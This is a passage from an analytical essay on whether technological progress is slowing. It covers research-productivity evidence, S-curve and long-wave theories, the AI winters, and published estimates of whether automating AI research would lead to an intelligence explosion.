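Acemoglu and colleagues also had to rule out the possibility that a common shock affected both suppliers and their customers. They repeated the analysis using only the part of suppliers' progress that matched trends in France, Germany and Britain, and got similar results. They still call their estimates "suggestive but far from definitive".

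Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, are more doubtful. They note that the manufacturing figures differ greatly from other productivity data, and that the study does not address the speedup of the mid-1990s or the slowdown that followed it. When they repeat the analysis with better data that cover broader industries, uneven progress among suppliers is, if anything, good for growth. This doesn't refute the theory, because broader categories could hide a bottleneck such as batteries inside a larger industry. But the estimate that bottlenecks explain most of the slowdown should carry little weight until someone reproduces it with better data.

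Even if the theory is right, it does not predict permanent stagnation. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes Acemoglu and colleagues' "perhaps even rash" prediction that productivity will take off if the lagging industries catch up. AI that mainly improved software would make progress across suppliers even more uneven, but AI that improved drugs and turbines could help many industries at once.

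### Gains that came once

The economists Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen are pessimistic because they think the inventions that changed daily life most came in a burst that ended well before the computer age. Cowen compares the early gains to low-hanging fruit. Gordon stresses that many of them could happen only once. Running water ended the work of carrying water by hand, and no later improvement in plumbing can save that labour again. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet and has hardly become faster since the 1960s.

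Gordon regards the strong productivity growth from 1996 to 2004 as a temporary exception and expects growth to return at best to the slower rates of 1973–1996. Mokyr, an economic historian who disagrees with both Gordon and Cowen, summarises their position in *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017) as the belief that technology is too exhausted to overcome other "headwinds" facing the economy. Cowen was less gloomy than Gordon and expected the United States to recover eventually.

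Gordon is right that these gains cannot happen again, but that is little evidence about whether others will replace them. Someone in 1870 could have said the same of steam power and the railways without foreseeing the effects of electricity. Gordon's argument is stronger as an account of why growth slowed after 1970 than as a forecast, because a forecast also requires some reason to think that neither AI, the obvious candidate, nor any other invention will bring comparable gains.

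### Rules and physical limits

If technology has stagnated, whether policy could reverse it depends on the cause. Knowledge Problem's *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation* contrasts the views of the investor Peter Thiel and the energy scholar Vaclav Smil. Thiel blames institutions, arguing that rich societies chose safety and regulation over ambitious projects, so progress continued mainly in software. Smil thinks the rapid advances of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were an anomaly and that slower change is normal. He points out that each shift from one dominant fuel to another, such as from wood to coal, has taken 50 to 60 years.

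A government could remove the kind of obstacle Thiel describes by changing its rules. It could also pay for more new power stations and pipelines, but they would still take time to build.

The same case can seem to support either view. Smil lists nuclear fission among the inventions that never met their full potential, while Thiel's side sees nuclear power as the kind of achievement that cautious societies stopped attempting. The political scientist Jon Askonas, who reviewed Smil's book, was sympathetic to it at first but came to think its examples showed a failure of imagination.

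Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell 18-fold in chips, where companies need no regulator's permission to try a new design, which suggests that institutions cannot be the whole explanation. The figures for drugs are harder to interpret because regulators decide how much evidence a company has to produce. Stricter rules could make research look less productive even if promising compounds were as easy to find as before. A country that relaxed those rules might get more drugs from the same research, but there is no similar rule to relax for transistors.

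### What the statistics miss

Mokyr argues that GDP and TFP are poor measures of recent progress because statisticians designed them for a "wheat-and-steel economy". These measures count little of the benefit of free digital services and can miss improvements in quality. He thinks the gap between measured and actual progress is growing, which matters because a constant gap would not make growth appear to slow down.

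This is a reasonable objection to Gordon, who relies on productivity figures. It is weaker against Bloom and colleagues, because their case studies measure progress in transistors, bushels and years of life, which don't depend on how statisticians value products such as search engines.

In a column for VoxEU, Mokyr also rejects the comparison with low-hanging fruit, because better scientific tools keep bringing new discoveries within reach. Better microscopes in the 1820s helped lead to the germ theory of disease, and X-ray crystallography, which dates from 1912, was crucial to finding the structure of DNA forty years later. New technology also creates new problems to solve. For example, bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, so people need new ones.

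The history of science clearly supports Mokyr on this, and the rise in the productivity of cancer research before the mid-1980s may be another example. But the researchers whose declining productivity Bloom and colleagues measured also had better tools. Chip designers had ever faster computers throughout the period and still needed 18 times as much effort. His reply works as a forecast only if the next tools improve research more than the previous ones did.

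### Research effort without more people

AI could be such a tool, and it could also do the research itself. If it did, falling birth rates would no longer limit research effort, and doubling that effort every 13 years would be a modest requirement for an industry that can buy more computers. But AI research itself might run into diminishing returns too quickly.

In their VoxEU column, Bloom and his co-authors acknowledged the hope that AI would make ideas easy to find for decades, but considered history books "usually a safer guide to the future" than science fiction. They concluded from history that progress requires large increases in research effort. AI might provide those increases, so their finding is more compatible with rapid progress than their scepticism suggests.

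*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, similarly observes that adding many AI researchers is the right solution if the main problem is that each researcher achieves less, but may not be if the problem lies elsewhere. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) studied American companies over four decades and found that they now produce more patents for a given amount of research. Growth in a company's patents is still about as strongly correlated with growth in its labour productivity as before, but the productivity growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined.

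Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a company can split one invention into several patents. But if patents had become less valuable, their link with productivity should have weakened, but it has been fairly steady. The magazine Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at turning inventions into productivity, because innovative companies struggle to gain market share. If so, adding AI researchers would produce more inventions without removing the main obstacle to growth.

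This would not explain the decline in research productivity for chips or crop yields, where Bloom and colleagues measured the technology directly. Both studies could therefore be right, because a given improvement can take more research than it used to while some improvements also have less effect on the economy.

### Answers that a computer can check

AI will probably add more to research in some fields than in others, because some ideas are much easier to test. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because proofs can be written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An AI system can therefore try a huge number of approaches and discard the failures, using little more than computing time.

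Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas are getting harder to find is compatible with AI systems solving problems only after a huge number of attempts. Such a system makes it practical to search for a hard idea, but doesn't make the idea easier to find.

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A trial of a heart drug has to run until enough patients have fallen ill or stayed well, and a failed attempt can harm people. A new energy source has to work at full scale and at a price people will pay, and then someone has to build it. AI may shorten the design stage in both fields, but we can't infer how much from its success in mathematics.

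## The case for waves and S-curves

American productivity grew slowly from 1973 to 1996, quickly until 2004, and slowly for years after that. A forecaster who looked at only one of these periods could have mistaken its growth rate for a permanent one. People who believe in waves expect such changes to continue, because they think each technology follows an S-curve and overall progress speeds up and slows down as one group of technologies gives way to the next.

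### Growth under competition

The physicist Theodore Modis, whose list of historical milestones Kurzweil used, has made the broadest claims for the S-curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that anything growing under competition eventually meets a ceiling. The more rabbits there are in a fenced field, the more young they have, but the less grass is left for each. A new product spreads in a similar way, because its owners recommend it to others but run out of people who don't have one. The growth rate is therefore proportional both to the size already reached and to the room left below the ceiling, so growth is fastest halfway up.

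Modis concludes that every real exponential trend is the early part of an S-curve. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he called this the simplest argument against a singularity. Kurzweil partly agrees. In *One Half an Argument*, he describes progress in computing as a cascade of S-curves, one for each technology. According to Modis, Kurzweil also accepts that the overall trend will eventually level off, but thinks this will happen too long after the singularity to matter in practice.

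Modis replies that the cascade itself forms a larger S-curve. In the second half of that curve, each new technology lasts for less time than the one before and adds less. Kurzweil also expects technologies to replace each other faster and faster, but he sees this as acceleration, while Modis sees it as exhaustion. The evidence favours Kurzweil if new technologies arrive sooner and each adds at least as much as the last, and Modis if the gains shrink along with the intervals.

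Modis applied this reasoning to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longer than any earlier version, and Vista lasted only 57% as long as XP, so he estimated that Windows would be 69% to 80% exhausted by 2012 and reach its limit by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP did.

He also argues that a trend begins to have serious effects on society at roughly 7% to 13% of its ceiling, so it can then grow at most about 14-fold. But nobody can calculate that percentage without already knowing the ceiling. For Moore's law, Modis assumed a ceiling at most eight times the level of the time. The largest Intel processors then had about 3 billion transistors, which implies a limit of about 25 billion. Some AI chips now have over 200 billion, although they are not the kind of processor he was tracking.

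### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

Suppose a technology starts at a level of 1 and at first doubles about once a year. The table shows its level under three different ceilings and with no ceiling.

| Ceiling | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 24 | 91 | 99.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 31 | 506 | 970 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | 32 | 929 | 7,662 |
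| None | 8 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

After five years, a ceiling of 1,000 has lowered the level by only 3% compared with growth without a ceiling, and a ceiling of 10,000 has lowered it by 0.3%. Few measures of technology are accurate enough to detect either difference. Ten years later, the level without a ceiling is more than 30 times the level with a ceiling of 1,000.

Modis works out how far an S-curve must rise before it visibly departs from an exponential. He suggests waiting for a gap of 15% between the two curves, which appears at 13% of the ceiling. A gap of 5% appears at just under 5% of the ceiling. If a forecaster's measurements are accurate to 5% and show no departure from an exponential, the ceiling is probably at least 20 times the present level, but it could equally well be 20 million times. If the technology doubles every year, a ceiling of 20 times the present level would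 allow about four more years of rapid growth, while 20 million times would allow about 24.

Modis's own work on world population shows how much an S-curve forecast depends on the data used. The curve he fitted to population since 1900 is already flattening. The one he fitted to population since the time of Christ reaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in about 2700. He puts the error on that figure at up to 75% either way, but even the bottom of the range is over 50 times today's population. (He also describes this curve as 23% complete, which cannot be right, since that would mean about 400 billion people are alive today.) He admits that forecasts for 2700 are closer to fiction than to science.

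### The forecast for the internet

In *The end of the internet rush* (2005), Modis put the share of Americans online at 68% and declared the boom years over. In a 2012 chapter, he put the ceiling at 72% for the United States, which he said had already reached it, and at about 67% for the European Union. He forecast that the share in the rest of the world would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years.

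Pew Research Center's *Internet use* reports that 68% of American adults were online in 2005, 74% in 2007, 83% in 2012, 90% in 2019 and 96% in 2025. Pew changed its survey method in 2023, but the figure had already reached 93% in 2021 under the old method. The forecast for poorer countries was even less accurate. APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts the number of people online at about 6 billion out of 8.3 billion in *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026). Even if everyone in the United States and the European Union is online, more than two-thirds of people elsewhere must be too.

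As Fisher and Severini note, Modis did not present the 72% as a firm scientific prediction. He also expected a new wave of growth after a lull of about a decade. But the United States had no lull. The share of adults online rose by 16 points between 2000 and 2005, and by another 18 points between 2005 and 2015. Modis was right that growth would slow as it does on an S-curve, but the curve was heading for a ceiling close to 100%. The internet also changed as it spread. Someone who saw no reason to buy a computer in 2005 might well have wanted a smartphone ten years later, and forecasters could not have learned that from data on early users.

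His AIDS forecast was much better. Using data up to 1988, when many people feared unlimited exponential growth, he predicted that the disease's share of American deaths would level off at 2.3% in the 1990s, and it did. AIDS already caused nearly 1% of deaths by 1988, about a third of the way to the ceiling, which made the bend in the curve easier to see. S-curves are useful at that stage, or when the ceiling is known independently, as it is for a percentage of the population, which can't exceed 100%. For technology as a whole, Fisher and Severini object that the model assumes the limit it is supposed to explain.

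### Fifty-year waves

Other theorists see waves in whole economies. In the 1920s the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev found what looked like cycles of 40 to 60 years in prices, growth rates and other statistics. According to Perez and Murray Leach (2022), in *Technological Revolutions*, he was imprisoned in 1930 and executed in 1938 because his theory implied that capitalism would keep renewing itself. In 1939 the economist Joseph Schumpeter attributed the cycles to innovation. He argued that major innovations come in clusters, and that each cluster drives a long upswing until the new industries mature and growth slows.

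In *Technological Transformations and Long Waves*, Ayres (1989) discusses two possible reasons why inventions cluster. One is that investors may avoid risky inventions while business is good and turn to them during a slump. The other is that inventions may depend on each other, as the car depended on steel, petrol and the internal-combustion engine, so a group becomes practical at about the same time. Ayres prefers the second.

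The economist Simon Kuznets objected in 1940 that Schumpeter had not proved that the 50-year cycles or the clusters existed. Ayres later reported that statistical tests support waves since 1890, but that the earlier evidence is weak for the large economies and comes mainly from unreliable commodity prices. He thinks the waves are fairly clear in hindsight but doubts that they form a regular cycle. There has been time for fewer than five complete 50-year waves since 1780, which is too few to show that they recur at regular intervals.

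Carlota Perez kept Schumpeter's clusters but gave up the claim that they cause regular swings in GDP. She divides each technological revolution into two periods. During installation, financiers pour money into the new technology, old industries lose jobs, and a bubble forms and bursts. During deployment, industrial companies take the lead from financiers, governments introduce new rules and welfare policies, and the benefits spread widely. The table uses Perez and Murray Leach's dates.

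| Revolution | Start | Crash and turning point | Years until the next start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and canals | 1771 | 1797–1801 | 58 |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1848–50 | 46 |
| Steel and electricity | 1875 | 1890–95 | 33 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1929–43 (US) | 63 |
| Information technology | 1971 | 2000–03, then 2008 onwards | – |

Events follow a similar order each time, but how long they take varies widely. In 2022 Perez and Murray Leach thought the world was still at the latest turning point, 14 years after the 2008 financial crisis. They expect a "golden age" to follow only if politicians steer the technology in directions that benefit both business and society, so no length of delay could prove them wrong. They come close to accepting this, since they hold that nobody can judge such frameworks correct or incorrect.

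### Innovations that do not wait

Waves could have a fixed length only if each major innovation began after the previous one had finished spreading. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen grants that this might happen when one technology dominates an economy so completely that people stop looking for alternatives. But people also constantly produce smaller innovations, which can start spreading before earlier ones have finished. Innovations also spread at different speeds. The web and the mobile phone appeared at about the same time, but phones spread faster in most countries because they were cheaper and easier to use. And if progress is accelerating, innovations should take less and less time to spread. Heylighen therefore expects irregular fluctuations around a rising trend. He finds regular cycles more plausible in earlier centuries, when inventions were fewer and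 change was slower.

The intervals in Perez's table are irregular, as Heylighen would expect, but they do not shrink, and the most recent completed one is the longest. A defender of Perez could reply that investors and governments, not inventors, are the ones who wait. This would explain why a crash tends to come before the widest benefits, but not why the whole process should take 50 years.

In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Leonid Grinin and his co-authors combine cycles with long-run acceleration. They divide the past 40,000 years into four stages of production, based in turn on hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, industry and trade, and science and automation. Every stage goes through the same six phases in roughly the same proportions, but each stage is much shorter than the last. The rate at which new phases begin follows a hyperbola that would reach infinity in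 the early 22nd century, but they expect progress to remain finite. They forecast a strong acceleration after the 2030s, partly because of ageing populations, and then a slowdown around the end of the century, when ageing begins to hold technology back.

Their hyperbola explains 99% of the variation in the data, which is less impressive than it sounds because they chose the phases and dates themselves. Almost any series in which each phase is much shorter than the last will fit some hyperbola well.

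### Faster modes and delayed gains

Hanson's growth modes resemble waves without the downswings. In his account, the world economy doubled about every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. Growth within each mode was roughly steady, and a faster mode took over after output had grown a few hundredfold. The first jump made growth about 250 times faster and the second about 60 times. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson has suggested machine intelligence as the most likely cause. Two centuries of steady industrial growth are little evidence against such a jump, because farming economies grew steadily for much longer before industry arrived.

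The productivity J-curve describes a shorter delay. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a general-purpose technology lowers measured productivity at first, because companies must invest in training, software and new ways of working that statisticians mostly do not count as output. Suppose a company's 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10%. If the new methods make everyone 20% more productive and the ten return to their old jobs, output rises to 120. Measured productivity is then a third above its low point, which exaggerates the real improvement of 20%. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimate that, after correcting for such hidden investment in computers and software, American TFP in 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figure.

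Ayres describes a similar delay in the early twentieth century. American labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year between 1900 and 1929. Until 1920, much of this growth came from heavy investment, and TFP grew by only 0.8% a year. After 1920, with most of the railways, power stations and telephone exchanges already in place, TFP grew faster than labour productivity for a time.

Weak productivity figures in the first years of AI adoption are therefore not evidence that AI has failed, although a useless technology would also produce them. Anyone who relies on the J-curve should be able to point to companies that are reorganising their work, and should say how long the gains might take to appear.

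### AI winters

AI research has had its own booms and collapses, and researchers call the collapses "AI winters". In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that the field had failed to deliver on its promises, and Britain cut most of its support. American military agencies also reduced their funding for open-ended AI research in the mid-1970s. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Many of them ran on expensive machines built for the programming language Lisp. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers could match their performance. Many companies also found expert systems costly to maintain.

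The S-curve describes part of this history well, since expert systems did reach a ceiling. But another method was only beginning its rise. In 1986, a year before the Lisp market collapsed, researchers popularised backpropagation, the technique developers still use to train neural networks. A loss of funding therefore doesn't show that the technology has plateaued. The timing of the two winters also gives no basis for predicting a third, since they began about 13 years apart and nothing comparable has happened in the almost 40 years since.

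In 2026, a third winter would mean that spending on AI research and computing fell sharply and stayed low for several years, because AI systems had stopped improving or customers had stopped finding them worth the cost. A stock-market crash, the bankruptcy of one AI company or a model that its developer held back for safety reasons would not count, nor would a fall in spending due to cheaper chips or more efficient training. After internet stocks crashed in 2000, the share of American adults using the internet still rose, from 52% that year to 61% in 2003. A crash in AI stocks might do more damage, because AI companies depend on investors to pay for enormous amounts of computing power. No winter in this sense had begun by December 2026.

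### Forecasts made in advance

Wave theorists have been better at predicting the order of events than their dates or how high a trend will go. Ayres wrote in 1989 that 30 years of investment in computers might soon raise productivity. American productivity growth picked up about seven years later. Ayres based this forecast on how earlier technologies had spread, not on a 50-year cycle.

Perez's scheme is harder to apply to AI because its forecast depends on where AI belongs in it. Perez and Murray Leach list AI among the technologies of the revolution that began in 1971. If they are right, the worst crash is probably over and widespread benefits could come next. If AI is the start of a new revolution, a bubble and a crash probably still lie ahead. The dates are consistent with either view, because earlier revolutions began 33 to 63 years apart and 55 years have passed since 1971.

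Modis has made unusually specific forecasts, so they are easier to check. He found that an S-curve fitted past American GDP about three times better than an exponential did, and predicted that growth would slow progressively from 2013. Instead, GDP grew by about 2.4% a year between 2012 and 2024, up from about 1.8% in the 12 years before.

Modis also used his historical milestones to test the S-curve against an exponential. The exponential implied new milestones as important as the internet or nuclear energy in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and an infinite amount of change soon after 2022. That did not happen. The S-curve put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. Many people would say that AI is already a milestone of that size, which would make 2033 several years too late. But which events count as milestones depends on who draws up the list, and Modis suspects that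 recent events look more important now than they will in a thousand years.

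## Do research returns fall faster than AI adds research effort?

Almost everyone in the debate over an intelligence explosion accepts that improvements to AI software get harder to find, but they disagree about how fast. If AI did all the research, progress would accelerate as long as r, the returns to software research, was above 1, because the research effort added by each improvement would outweigh the growing difficulty. Several groups have tried to measure r, and many of their estimates are so close to 1 that whether they are above or below it depends on the choice of data.

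### How to estimate r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth in a program's algorithmic efficiency by the growth in the research effort behind it. Suppose the number of people working on some kind of software doubles twice, from 100 to 400, while its efficiency doubles three times. Then r is 3/2, or 1.5, which is above the threshold. (For growth that doesn't come in whole doublings, the same division works with the logarithms of the yearly increases.)

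But researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and AI companies' computing power has grown faster than their staff. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the growth of all research inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. Suppose the developers in the example spend a third of their budget on people and two-thirds on computing power, and their computing power doubles four times. Research effort then doubles (⅓ × 2) + (⅔ × 4) = 3⅓ times, and r falls to 0.9. If computing power then stopped growing, an explosion would be even less likely, because AI would be adding to only one of the two inputs.

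The estimate of r depends just as much on who counts as a researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, r is about 1.1 when only staff at the leading companies are counted and 4.4 when research and engineering staff across the sector are. The narrower count leaves out academics whose ideas the companies use, while the broader one probably includes many people who have no influence on the best models.

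### The published estimates

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho produced Epoch AI's estimates, including one below 1 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared software progress in several areas of computer science with the number of researchers in each and found that software probably improved faster than research effort grew. The table shows the main estimates, most of them as Tadepalli reports them.

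| Source | Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI systems in use | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | – | 1–4 |

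Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. The figure for language models is the most relevant to today's AI, and its whole range is above 1. But relying on it heavily would be a mistake. Ho and Whitfill warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise.

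Computing power was growing rapidly while this progress took place, which is partly why Eth and Davidson settled on the lower range of 0.5 to 2. In an earlier analysis, Davidson lowered his median estimate to about 3 for a similar reason, then lowered it again because researchers with fixed hardware cannot make the easy improvements that become available at each larger scale.

### Gains that depend on scale

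Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a network processes each piece of text. It might improve efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. If a company invents such a method and then builds bigger computers, part of the measured gain depends on the bigger computers. That part would be missing from a software explosion, in which computing power hardly grows.

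The correction for this could be very large. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Tadepalli uses, accounted for a roughly 6,900-fold gain in AI training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If we divide by the recent growth in company staff, the full gain implies an r of 0.9, and the factor of 2.6 alone implies an r of only 0.1.

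Davidson expects the true correction to be small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing power does not grow much in that time. Suppose a company trains this year's model with three times last year's computing power, and last year's methods would have needed ten times last year's computing power to match it. The apparent gain is 10/3, or 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could train another model with this year's methods and last year's computing power. If last year's methods would need 2.5 times that amount to match the result, the gain that matters for a software explosion is 2.5-fold.

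Davidson's argument is a good reason to reject an r of 0.1, since nobody expects computing power to return to its 2012 level. But a small correction can matter when r is close to the threshold. With company staff growing 2.4-fold a year, the correction in this example lowers r from 1.4 to just under 1.1.

### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

The standard model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model also treats enough copies of a weak AI system as equal to a strong one.

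In Tadepalli's alternative, AI research consists of many tasks that can only partly replace each other. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. The number of human researchers and total computing power stay fixed.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough computing power for AI to do the work of 100 more. If AI can only ever do half of the tasks, the company's output can't exceed that of about 590 researchers, however efficient AI becomes, because people still have to do the other half. This estimate uses Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61. If AI learns to do 90% of the tasks but becomes no more efficient, output stays at 200 researchers' worth, because the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

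A software explosion therefore requires both kinds of improvement to be fast enough:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort > 1

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort] > 1

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. The first condition is the usual test of r, applied to the cost of running AI systems instead of the cost of training them. The second compares research effort with the limit that human-only tasks place on it. If σ is low, the human-only share has to shrink faster. The smaller of the two returns determines whether progress eventually accelerates.

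### How the simulations reach 49%

To estimate efficiency growth, Tadepalli gives half the weight to a study of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After removing the effect of better hardware, the study found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. The other half goes to three measures of training efficiency. Together they imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the efficiency returns are 1.07.

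One of those three measures is the scale-independent 2.6-fold gain over 11 years. It has only a sixth of the weight, but without it the efficiency returns would be about 1.26.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns from time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If research work has the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. Under these assumptions, the capability returns are 3.45, far above the threshold.

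That margin is uncertain. The 60% figure depends on the 15 tasks in the sample that take people more than four hours. Capability returns fall to about 1.4 if the fit starts at one hour instead, or if no task can replace any other, and to about 0.5 with both changes. METR's tasks also have clear goals, are scored automatically and need little outside context, so AI may be taking over real research more slowly.

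Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them, the capability condition alone in 37%, the efficiency condition alone in 7%, and neither in 7%.

Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

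The 49% figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and he says it is not the probability of an explosion. A small change in what counts as research effort can move the central estimate across the threshold. His baseline counts only staff. If it also counted computing power for experiments, as Ho and Whitfill have done, effort would have grown 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the returns would fall to 0.8 for efficiency and 2.6 for capability. He uses this faster growth only as the top of his range because, he argues, his model covers the computing power that runs AI researchers and not the computing power that tests their ideas.

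Other choices in the model make an explosion look less likely than it may be. Some research tasks always remain with humans, so the model cannot represent fully automated research. An AI system that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive much of the acceleration.

### A loop five to ten times too weak

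The futurist and novelist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reaches a much more sceptical conclusion. On current data, he thinks the self-improvement loop "would need to be roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". He illustrates this with the model that Cunningham and colleagues developed, in which the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability

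Each of the three numbers is the percentage response to a 1% change. If the returns are 1.2 and the two effects are 0.5 and 0.8, for example, the product is 0.48. A 1% improvement in efficiency then leads to a further improvement of only 0.48%, so the loop fades. The loop sustains itself when the product is above 1. Naam's estimate therefore implies that the product is currently between 0.1 and 0.2.

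Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation is less pessimistic. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents became available. The loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it needs, and they add that the gain per point has recently been rising. If the 15% threshold is right, a loop as weak as Naam's would mean that each point adds only 1.5% to 3%. Naam could also reach his result with a higher threshold, if he thinks that research has lower returns.

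Tadepalli and Naam disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because they partly describe different stages of automation. Suppose the returns to research are 1.07, as in Tadepalli's baseline, but people still do most of the work, so making AI systems 1% more productive adds only 0.15% to total research effort. That extra effort makes AI about 0.16% more productive, roughly a sixth of the 1% needed to sustain the feedback loop. If AI later supplied nearly all the effort, the same initial improvement would lead to a further gain of almost 1.07%. The loop could therefore become strong enough to sustain itself without any change in how hard ideas are to find.

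The first of Naam's main arguments, as summarised in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), is that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. This supports a low estimate for today's loop, but is little evidence of what would happen once AI could do the longer pieces too.

But Naam also doubts that full automation would be enough, and here he and Tadepalli disagree. Naam argues that faster AI progress will take exponentially more money and computing power. If research effort includes those resources, the efficiency returns are about 0.8, and progress would slow down even if AI did all the research. If it includes only staff, the returns are 1.07, and progress would speed up. How research effort is defined matters more than their disagreement about benchmarks. Naam thinks real research is much harder than METR's tests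 suggest, but that alone would prevent an explosion only if Tadepalli's capability returns of 3.45 were about three and a half times too high.

Counting computing power seems right to me for the past, since companies would not have spent so much on experiments that contributed nothing.

 It is less certain as a guide to the future, because AI may learn to get more from each experiment.

Other sceptics also point to rising costs. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But every model discussed here already assumes that ideas get harder to find, and mild diminishing returns would only delay an explosion.

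All these estimates also assume that AI researchers will face the same diminishing returns as human ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, thinks they could do better. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already excels at, where a system can check its answers, keep trying and combine ideas from neighbouring fields. If he is right, AI could find many improvements that people have missed, and r would be higher than past research suggests, at least until those improvements ran out.

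### What AI companies could publish

Estimates of how fast efficiency is growing vary greatly. The table shows several that Cunningham and colleagues list, each divided by two measures of research effort, staff alone (2.4-fold growth a year) and staff plus computing power (3.2-fold). Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training a model.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | r, counting staff only | r, counting computing power too |
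|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining in general | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.46 | 1.09 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.68 | 2.00 |

AI companies could narrow this range considerably by publishing exactly how much computing power they used for their models since 2024, for which outsiders have only uncertain estimates. They could also run and publish the test that Davidson proposes, which is to train a model with new methods and the previous year's computing power.

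The most useful figures on research effort would be how much companies spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research, and how fast each is growing. By one outside estimate, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. There is no public data on how much computing power any company devotes to AI systems that do research.

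Two members of Cunningham's team (METR, 2026) identify a different gap as the most important, namely how much an increase in AI capability speeds up algorithmic progress. Tadepalli infers this from the tasks AI can do instead of measuring it directly. Anthropic has data that could test his inference. It has sorted its research and development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals. The full list would show whether real research has as many long tasks as METR's tests, and repeated ratings would show how quickly AI is automating them.

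Even with complete records, the effects of staff, computing power and AI assistance would be hard to separate, because all three have grown together. Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments. For example, a company could give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and AI assistance for a few months, then compare how much each team improved the efficiency of the same model.

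## Can computing power, data or time stop the loop?

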